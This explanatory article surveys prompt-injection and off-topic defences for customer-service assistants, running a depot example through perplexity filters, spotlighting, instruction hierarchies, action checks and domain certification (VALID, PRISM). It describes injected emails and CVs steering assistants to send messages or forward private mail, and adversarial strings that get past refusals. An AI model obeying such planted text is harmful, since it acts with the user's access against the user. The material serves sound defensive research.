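If each refused customer makes a phone call that costs the company £2, and each off-topic answer wastes 10p of computation, Mistral's errors cost about £5,300 and Llama's about £80. Mistral has a much higher score, but Llama is cheaper unless the average off-topic answer costs more than about £170. Harmful advice or an embarrassing answer that is widely shared could easily cost more than that, but most cover letters would not.

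By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, the assistant in this example should refuse only when the odds that a message is off-topic are above 20 to 1, because refusing a genuine customer is 20 times as bad as answering an off-topic request. It should refuse a request about drug doses at much lower odds, because a bad answer might do far more harm than losing a customer. Using the same threshold for every subject would therefore make the assistant refuse too many harmless questions or answer too many dangerous ones.

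A company can limit the damage without relying entirely on the model's judgement. The analyst Ian Jacobs, quoted by CX Foundation, recommends enforcing scope in the product as well as in the prompt. For example, an assistant that can't change prices can't apply a bad discount, although it might still promise one. A separate model could also check each request against the policy before the assistant replies, but it would face the same difficult judgement. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested several models on this kind of check and found the problem challenging.

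The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues showed 480 people different replies to potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave general information but no specifics reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Reactions depended most on whether the reply matched the person's expectations. The motive each person was assigned, harmless or malicious, made almost no difference.

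That study concerned safety, not topic limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But people who ask a parcel company's assistant for a cover letter probably half expect it to decline, and a short explanation of what it is for should satisfy most of them, whereas someone with a missing parcel expects help. When the assistant can't tell which kind of request it has received, asking "Is this about a delivery?" takes only a few seconds, and a way to reach a human employee protects the customer if the assistant still gets it wrong.

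## Instructions hidden in ordinary-looking text

A customer who asks the parcel company's assistant for a cover letter is off-topic, but is still someone the assistant is meant to serve. Many assistants also read emails, web pages and files by people who aren't using the assistant. If one of these texts contains a command, the model may carry it out. This has been called prompt injection since 2022. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where users put the command in their own message, from indirect injection, where the command is in material that the model retrieves. In the indirect case the user is often the victim, because the model acts with the user's access to email and files.

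### One sentence from two sources

Suppose an employee at one of the company's depots asks an assistant to summarise the latest email, which comes from a contractor:

"The new scanners arrive on Thursday. Please tell the night shift to leave their old ones at the front desk."

A good summary gives the delivery date and mentions the contractor's request. But an assistant that can send messages might write to the night shift, which nobody at the depot asked it to do. The contractor has done nothing wrong and probably expected a person to read the email. Hines, Lopez and colleagues call this "accidental" injection in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). A dishonest sender could use the same weakness to do harm, for example by getting the assistant to forward the user's private emails.

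The contractor's sentence is plain English, so its perplexity is low. It is also about depot business, so it would pass a test of task membership. A filter like the one in *Trust The Typical*, which flags prompts unlike accepted ones, would probably not flag it either. Yet if the employee had typed the same sentence, the assistant should have sent the message. Any score computed from the sentence alone is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the assistant should obey.

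The assistant must identify who is entitled to instruct it. Four cases show that this is a separate question from whether the text belongs to its task.

| Text | Source | About depot business? | Entitled to instruct? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell the night shift to leave their old scanners at the front desk" | Employee | Yes | Yes | Send the message |
| The same sentence | Contractor's email | Yes | No | Mention the request in the summary |
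| "Write me a cover letter" | Employee | No | Only within the assistant's job | Decline |
| "Preheat the oven to 180°C" | Newsletter in the inbox | No | No | Summarise it as part of a recipe |

A person can also authorize an instruction that someone else wrote. If the employee reads the summary and replies "Yes, do what the contractor asks", the assistant should carry out the request in the email. An assistant that ignored all instructions in documents would not do what the employee asked.

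Models confuse the two sources because both arrive as tokens in one sequence. David C compares this with an old weakness of databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and some databases ran them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command, but a language model has no such separation. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering a recruitment system to approve it. David C thinks developers may never be able to rule out such attacks completely.

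### How a perplexity filter works

One early defence looked for odd wording. In 2023, researchers showed that a program could search for strings of tokens that made a model answer requests it normally refused. The strings were mostly gibberish, so a filter on input perplexity seemed a natural way to catch them. Such a filter works as follows:

1. A language model computes the surprisal of every token in the text.
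2. The filter averages the surprisals over the whole text. Alternatively, it averages them over each window of, say, 20 tokens and keeps the highest average.
3. The developer scores a collection of normal texts in the same way and picks a threshold that only a few of them exceed, perhaps 1%.
4. The filter flags any new text above the threshold, and the system blocks it or checks it further.

Measuring perplexity over windows helps with long documents, where averaging over the whole text can hide a short odd passage. If a 20-token passage averages 8 bits per token, a window that covers just that passage has a perplexity of 256, however long the document is.

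But windows also give a normal text more chances to exceed the threshold. If each window of ordinary prose has a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a 100-token email with five windows has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and a 1,000-token email with 50 windows has a chance of nearly 5%.

### What the filters caught

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-generated attacks. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. However, some of the roughly 175,000 normal prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These included program code, mathematics, misspelt English, text in other languages and very short prompts.

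Short texts are a problem because they have few other tokens to offset a surprising one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives the harmless sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data was about 1,000, so the extra letter would have been enough to get the sentence flagged.

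Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and length. The machine-made attacks were long, because each added a string to a complete request, while many of the normal prompts with very high perplexity were short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 written by people. The human-written attacks were in ordinary prose and had perplexity similar to that of normal prompts.

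Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a collection of harmful requests without added strings. The filters caught essentially all the garbled attacks. The whole-text filter also wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the window filter 9%, with rates for individual models between about 2% and 16%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false alarms to justify blocking flagged prompts outright, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need another check.

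Both studies concerned users' own requests, but Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested a perplexity filter on emails that Gemini 1.5 models retrieved. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the filter caught 75% of garbled attacks on the smaller model and 69% on the larger one, but 0% of two kinds of attack written in natural language. If 10 of a depot's 10,000 emails contained garbled attacks, the filter would catch about 7 of them and also flag about 100 normal emails. It would not flag the contractor's request, or a malicious one in equally good English.

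Even some automated attacks hardly change perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 examples. An attack raised the average perplexity in only nine of them, and normal texts varied so much that any threshold would have made many errors. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead look for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty partway through a prompt. This may better detect strings that a program has added, but a sentence that a contractor wrote along with the rest of the email causes little such rise.

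### Detectors that look for commands

Other detectors look for injected commands instead of odd wording. *PIArena* (2026) tested several of them on questions about research papers. The table shows how useful the system's answers were when the papers contained no attack, and how often the strongest of three attacks succeeded.

| Detector | Usefulness on clean papers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
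| None | 0.28 | 99% |
| PIGuard | 0.28 | 83% |
| PromptGuard | 0.28 | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 0.04 | 4% |
| Attention Tracker | 0 | 0% |

The two detectors that stopped the attack blocked nearly everything, including clean papers, while the two that let clean papers through missed most of the attacks.

Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with a general safety classifier, which flagged 31% of harmless emails in tests with the larger Gemini 1.5 model and 82% with the smaller one. The harmless emails were spam, which may have resembled the unsafe content the classifier had learned to recognise. Asking Gemini itself whether an email contained an injection worked much better, with false alarms on at most 2% of emails.

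### Marking which text is data

The software that fetches an email can identify it as coming from outside, even if the model can't do so from the wording. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed three ways to pass this information to the model, which they call spotlighting. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the document's words, so that "The new scanners arrive" becomes "The^new^scanners^arrive". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. In each case, the system prompt describes the marking and forbids the model to follow instructions in the marked text.

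Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an order to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the order at least half the time when summarising the documents. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, delimiters roughly halved that rate, and datamarking reduced it to 3.1%. Datamarking didn't affect the model's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding reduced the rate to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread the encoded text, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models.

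Later tests with stronger attacks were less encouraging. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues found that the best attack succeeded 75% of the time against a form of datamarking, and 82% when it was tuned against the defence. They also found that the marking worked mainly by breaking the injected command into unusual tokens, so it may have done less than its inventors hoped to show the model where the text came from. In *LongPIBench* (2026), where a small Llama model summarised emails, delimiters reduced the attack success rate only from 97% to 90%.

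Marking assumes that the software can identify which text is from outside and that the assistant should not follow any instructions in that text. The first assumption is reasonable when a program fetches the email. It fails if the employee pastes the contractor's email into the chat, because the software then receives it as part of the employee's message. The second assumption fails if the employee has asked the assistant to work through a list of jobs in a colleague's email.

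### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the system message first, then the user, then the model's own earlier output, and finally the output of tools such as web searches. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. In the second, lower-ranked text contained an instruction that conflicted with the model's job, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen that instruction.

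The model resisted attacks much better, including kinds that were not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations of higher-ranked instructions as more serious during training.

OpenAI's current ranking has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express it as a rule about sets. Starting at the top, each source narrows the set of acceptable replies:

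new set = old set ∩ replies that satisfy this source, if any reply is in both

new set = old set, otherwise

Suppose the developer requires replies in English, the employee asks for a one-sentence summary, and an email demands a reply in French. The first two instructions allow only a one-sentence summary in English, so the model ignores the email's demand.

The contractor's request is harder, because the assistant could summarise the email and also write to the night shift. Under a literal reading of the rule, it should do both. The two instructions conflict only if "summarise this email" means "summarise it and do nothing else". Ranking therefore determines which instruction takes priority, but doesn't by itself determine whether the contractor may give instructions at all. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the model should ignore any instruction in a web page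 or tool output. That assumption gives the right result for the contractor's email, but not for the colleague's list of jobs.

To train a model on the ranking, Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting messages and revise them after seeing which ones worked. The training also included permitted requests that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message said was not confidential. These requests were meant to keep the model from learning to refuse whenever it saw the word "password". The table shows the results for GPT-5 Mini.

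| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting lower-ranked instructions, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisting people who adapted their attacks to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Handling permitted requests, similar to those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Handling permitted requests, from another collection | 91% | 90% |

On the last test, the model still failed about one in ten permitted requests, so training had made attacks harder but had not eliminated false alarms. The perfect score in the row above is partly due to how closely those requests resembled the training examples.

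Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injected emails paired with replies that did only what the user had asked. As with perplexity filters, gibberish was much easier to stop than prose. In the email test, the garbled attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% on Gemini 2.0, while the success rate of the best natural-language attack fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In a test with calendar invitations, which the training didn't cover, the garbled attack never succeeded, but the best natural-language attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

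Newer models do far better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's successor failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

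These rates are for particular collections of attacks and don't measure a given user's chance of suffering one. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and at a failure rate of 0.21%, about two in 1,000 attempts would succeed.

Ranking instructions by source depends on the software labelling each text with the right source, and on each label matching a single level of authority. But the label "tool" can cover both a depot's staff rota and a stranger's email. If the rota includes the instruction "ring the manager before changing this shift", the assistant should probably follow it. A model that treats all tool output alike has to either ignore that instruction or give the stranger's email the same authority.

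### Limiting what a document can set off

A system can also check the action instead of the text. Shi and colleagues gave a second model the user's request and the assistant's proposed action, but not the retrieved document. In the depot example, this model would see a request for a summary and a proposed message to the night shift, a mismatch that is obvious however well the contractor writes. The best attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 0.4% of the time against this check, or 3% when the attacking program could refine its attempts against it.

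The check requires only a record of which words came from the user. It is weaker when the instruction in the document is for the same kind of action the user asked for, because the action then looks plausible. It might also block useful steps that seem unrelated to the user's request, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

David C recommends a stricter rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. When an assistant reads text from some party, the software reduces the assistant's privileges to those of that party. The contractor isn't allowed to message the night shift through the depot's system, so an assistant that has just read the contractor's email isn't either. The software has to track whose text the model has read, but it doesn't have to recognise which sentences are commands. The rule makes the assistant less useful, because the employee has to approve the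 message or send it personally.

How strict to be depends on what the assistant could do by mistake. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. Willison argues that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The depot might reasonably let its assistant send messages about old scanners, since a second message can correct a mistaken one, but not let it issue refunds after reading a stranger's email.

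## Limiting what a system can say with a small model of its domain

Checking an assistant's reply, like checking its actions, works however cleverly the request is worded. A customer can disguise a request for a cover letter in many ways, but the reply is useless to them unless it contains a cover letter. Checking replies is also fairer to people who spell badly. The message "parsel 4471 nt arived" is hard to predict, but a good answer to it is ordinary prose about a delivery. The drawback, as with the news summariser's output scores, is that the system has to write the reply first.

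Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, used a check of this kind to prove a limit on off-topic output. The limit holds for every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented, whereas testing a model that has been instructed to refuse off-topic requests covers only the prompts the testers tried.

The deployer first chooses a forbidden set of off-topic replies that somebody might want or that could do harm. This set includes advice on tax fraud and may include love poems, which are harmless but cost money to generate. The deployer can ignore off-topic text that nobody would want, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times.

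For a single reply y, an atomic certificate is a number ε(y) such that

P(system replies y, given prompt x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x

A domain certificate is a single number ε that is at least as large as ε(y) for every forbidden reply y. Nobody can list all the forbidden replies, so Emde and colleagues calculated ε from a sample of them.

### The VALID algorithm

The algorithm, VALID, uses two models. A general model L writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G scores them. The guide learns from scratch on text from the domain and nothing else. For each prompt x, the system works as follows:

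1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gave this answer after reading the prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same answer without the prompt.
3. The system releases the answer if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold in bits per token.
4. Otherwise, L writes another answer. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

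This is a likelihood ratio between a general and a specialised model, except that only the general model receives the prompt. An attacker who controls the prompt therefore cannot change the probability that the guide gives to a particular answer.

The proof of the limit is short. Rearranging the condition in step 3 shows that the system releases y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

On the first attempt, L writes y with probability L(y|x). If y meets the condition, this probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and if it doesn't, the system never releases y for that prompt. The same limit applies to each later attempt, which takes place only if all the earlier ones failed. Adding up T attempts gives

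P(system replies y, given x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the limit holds for every prompt. Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.01, so that G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 2, the factor 2^(kN) is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², so the probability that the system gives this answer on a single attempt is at most about 10⁻²⁸. Five attempts raise the limit to about 5 × 10⁻²⁸.

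Under this rule, an attacker who wants a particular answer must find a prompt that makes it likely enough for the model to produce, but not so likely that the system rejects it. Emde and colleagues give the example of the answer "The cow drinks milk". Telling the model to repeat that sentence makes it very probable, which raises the ratio and gets the answer rejected. Asking which animal drinks milk makes the same sentence less probable, so the system may release it.

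A company could avoid all this by letting the small model answer customers itself, but the answers would be poor. On an artificial task of rearranging strings of characters, a small model trained only on the domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### Adjusting for length

Without the N in step 3, the threshold would be too strict for long answers. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both an answer from the domain and a foreign answer, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The ratio of L's probability to the guide's is therefore 2 per token for the first answer and 10 for the second. These ratios multiply with every token, so a long answer from the domain can have a higher total ratio than a short foreign one.

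| Tokens | Ratio, answer from the domain | Ratio, foreign answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000,000,000 |

Any fixed threshold on the ratio that accepts the ten-token answer from the domain, at 1,024, also accepts the two-token foreign answer, at 100. Dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens gives 1 bit for domain text and about 3.3 bits for foreign text, so k = 2 separates them at every length. But as with perplexity, averaging over tokens can miss a short foreign passage in a long answer.

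### Tests on Shakespeare, computing and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains. For Shakespeare's plays and computing news, the general model was a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. For medical questions, it was Llama 3 8B. The medical guide had 184 million parameters and learned from about 200,000 questions and answers in PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research, and then from Llama's own answers to such questions. The foreign answers in the medical test came from SQuAD, the reading test, with its medical topics removed.

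In each of the three domains, the team set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of answers from that domain. At that setting, at least 95% of foreign answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions, the threshold that best separated the two groups, k = 5.35, rejected 99% of foreign answers and 1% of medical ones.

A tight certificate requires a stricter threshold than good detection does. The system had to reject 15% of medical answers to bring the limit for every foreign answer in the sample down to 10⁻⁵. On PubMedQA's own test, Llama scored 73.4% without restrictions, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written reference answer, so the test didn't check the explanations Llama would have written.

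The guide worked much worse on medical questions from another source. On the medical parts of MMLU, the collection of exam questions, the score fell from 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which sets no limit, to 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues found that the guide gave many of these exam answers probabilities closer to those of foreign text. The questions are clearly medical, but the guide had learned what PubMedQA looks like. A parcel company that trained a guide on last year's replies might likewise find that it rejects correct answers about a new service.

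Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rate of false rejections, while the limit on each answer rose only fivefold. But extra attempts also give foreign answers more chances to be accepted. If each answer to an off-topic request has a 1% chance of acceptance, the system has a 4.9% chance of releasing one within five attempts. The company would also pay for nearly five answers to each such request, since most of them would be rejected.

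### A limit on each answer

The certificate limits the probability of each particular forbidden answer, but a company cares about the probability that its assistant gives any forbidden answer, which can be much higher. Suppose a cover letter has 40 places where the writer could choose either of two words, which makes 2⁴⁰ versions, or about a trillion. If each version has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to about 110. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the assistant could write a cover letter every time someone asked and still satisfy the certificate.

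Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the total would require adding up the limits for all forbidden answers, and that there are far too many to do this. Even if someone could do the sum, it would probably be useless. For forbidden answers of N tokens, the sum is

T × 2^(kN) × (total probability that G gives to forbidden answers of that length)

With k = 5.35 and N = 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about 10³². The sum would be below 1 only if the guide gave all forbidden answers of that length a combined probability of less than about 10⁻³². A small language model surely goes off topic more often than that.

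Any particular long answer is improbable even without VALID. In the example with ten-token answers, L gives both the domain answer and the foreign one a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A system with no guide could obtain a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ by withholding every answer that L gives a higher probability. It would withhold a short answer like "Yes" and release almost every cover letter. So a small ε doesn't by itself show that a system stays on topic. The number of foreign answers VALID rejects in tests is better evidence for it.

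Without VALID, an attacker might make a model repeat a chosen forbidden sentence almost every time. The certificate makes this impossible if the guide assigns the sentence a low enough probability. This would help a company worried about one exact text, but not a company worried about poems in general.

The distinction also affects how a company should choose ε. Emde and colleagues suggest about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer from its sample per year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so each forbidden answer in the sample would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. If the sample contained 1,000 forbidden answers, the certificate would allow about 315 appearances a year in total.

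Emde and colleagues measured VALID's improvement on the unrestricted model by dividing the probability that the unrestricted model gave each foreign answer after an ordinary prompt by the limit under VALID. They used this probability because no useful provable limit is known for the unrestricted model. An attacker could find a prompt that makes the answer more probable, so the ratio understates the improvement. In the medical test, with 10% false rejections, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and the ratio was above 10⁶ for 99% of foreign answers.

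These figures again compare single answers, and they look large partly because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 30-token answer, a ratio of 10²⁴ is a factor of about 6 per token. When the team repeated the comparison with foreign answers that Llama had written itself, the median ratio was 10³³, but one answer in ten had a limit at least 100 million times higher than its ordinary probability.

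### Answers that fit the domain but not the question

The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so it gives an answer the same probability whatever the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to "How often is a tax report due?", but as an answer to "How often should I shower?" it is off-topic and "terrible advice". Training the general model to write fuller answers would help, since "You should shower once a year" doesn't look like tax advice.

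The medical tests largely avoided this problem by leaving out foreign answers of fewer than ten tokens. One of the removed answers, "10 million people every year", could have described either visitors to a place or people affected by a disease. Customer service involves many short answers, and "Yes, that's fine" could follow almost any question. Giving the guide the prompt would solve this, but then an attacker could influence both models.

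A small guide also can't reliably tell true answers from false ones. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is unsafe in pregnancy" share nearly all their words and both sound medical, so a model of medical prose may give them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues say that VALID can silence a model but probably can't align it. A guide trained on Air Canada's replies would probably have accepted its chatbot's false statement that a bereavement fare could be claimed after travel, because it resembled other sentences about fares.

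### Starting from a pretrained guide

A guide with wider knowledge might make fewer mistakes, but a general pretrained model also gives a high probability to answers from outside the domain. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tried to correct this with PRISM, a method that further trains Llama 3.2 1B using 20,000 medical and 20,000 non-medical answers. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability of the medical answers and lowers the probability of the others. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores how medical an answer looks. The proof still works with such a score, because it requires only that the guide's output not depend on the prompt.

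Zhang and colleagues also retested the medical guide that Emde and colleagues released. The table shows scores on PubMedQA, where Llama without restrictions scored 73.4% in the original study and 72.5% in the new one.

| Guide | Certificate of 10⁻⁵ | Certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, original study | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retested | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

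VALID probably scored lower in the new study because the study used a wider range of foreign answers, including ChatGPT's replies to real users. A domain certificate has to cover the forbidden answer with the highest limit, so one foreign answer that the guide scores like a medical one can force a much stricter threshold. A certificate calculated from a sample can therefore fail to cover a forbidden answer outside that sample.

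VALID still detected non-medical conversations with 25 chatbots well, with an AUROC of 0.970. But to prove any limit below 1 for all the non-medical answers, it had to reject more than half of the medical ones. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could prove such limits while rejecting fewer than 20%. Of 100 mathematics problems that a language model had disguised as medical stories, VALID caught 86, but at a threshold that also rejected 17% of genuine medical answers. PRISM-BC caught all 100 without rejecting any medical answers.

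To test whether the methods could detect false answers, the team reversed PubMedQA's correct answers and had Llama write convincing explanations for the false ones. The AUROC for separating these from genuine answers was 0.801 for VALID, 0.841 for Llama 3.2 1B without further training, and 0.924 for PRISM-BC. Wider knowledge may have helped, though a detector could also have recognized the style of the false explanations. PRISM doesn't solve the "Once a year" problem, because its guide doesn't receive the prompt either.

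Unlike VALID's guide, PRISM needs examples of foreign answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are easy to collect, because almost any general chat data will do with the medical conversations removed. PRISM-BC is in effect a trained classifier of replies, and its high accuracy is a better reason to use it than its certificate.

### Limits on all forbidden answers together

VALID can't usefully limit the total probability of forbidden answers because its threshold grows with length. If the log ratio had to stay below a fixed K, that total would be at most T × 2^K times the guide's total for the same answers. With one attempt (T = 1), K = 10 and a guide that produces a forbidden answer one time in a million, the limit would be about one in 1,000. But a fixed K would reject most long answers, including good ones, for the same reason that no fixed threshold worked in the example with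 ratios of 2 and 10 per token.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) obtains a limit on the total by comparing several models that all receive the prompt. One model, picked at random, writes an answer, and the system computes the answer's probability under every model. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the company hopes are safe. For example, with three models and s equal to 2, an answer that has a probability of 0.01 under one model and 0.0001 under the other two is released about 3% of the time. If all three give it 0.01, the system always releases it. The system abstains after rejecting R answers.

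For any set of unwanted answers, the chance of releasing one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. If two of the three models would go off-topic one time in a million on some prompt, ten attempts give a limit of one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the third. Nobody has to define the unwanted answers in advance. But the guarantee depends on how safe the safest models are on that prompt, and Kalai and colleagues note that some attacks work on many models. Even harmless models may assign very different probabilities to the same answer, in which case the system often abstains.

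*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the answer while the model is writing it. At each token, the system mixes the probabilities of a capable model with those of a small trusted one, and a budget limits how far the mixture can move from the trusted model over the whole answer. The method is meant to prevent copying of copyrighted books, so its trusted model was trained only on openly licensed text. A company could use a small model of its domain instead.

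The budget usually limits an average log ratio, which is weaker than it sounds. If the trusted model goes off-topic one time in a million, an average budget of 2 bits still allows the mixture to do so about 13% of the time. He et al. also prove a version that limits the largest ratio, which with 2 bits would allow only four times in a million. Both versions depend on how the trusted model responds to the prompt, so an attack that works on the trusted model weakens the guarantee.

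A company can also estimate the total probability of an off-topic answer to one prompt by sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method for bounding the rate of harmful answers, which would work equally well for off-topic ones. If none of 1,000 independent answers to a prompt is off-topic, the true rate is below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. This bound covers every off-topic answer the model could give to that exact prompt, provided that someone can recognise such answers. VALID's limit instead covers every prompt, but only one answer at a time.

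Nazeri and colleagues' own method gives a proven lower bound on the rate of harmful answers. It steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the ones it finds. This could show the parcel company that an assistant sometimes writes cover letters, even if none appeared in 1,000 ordinary samples.
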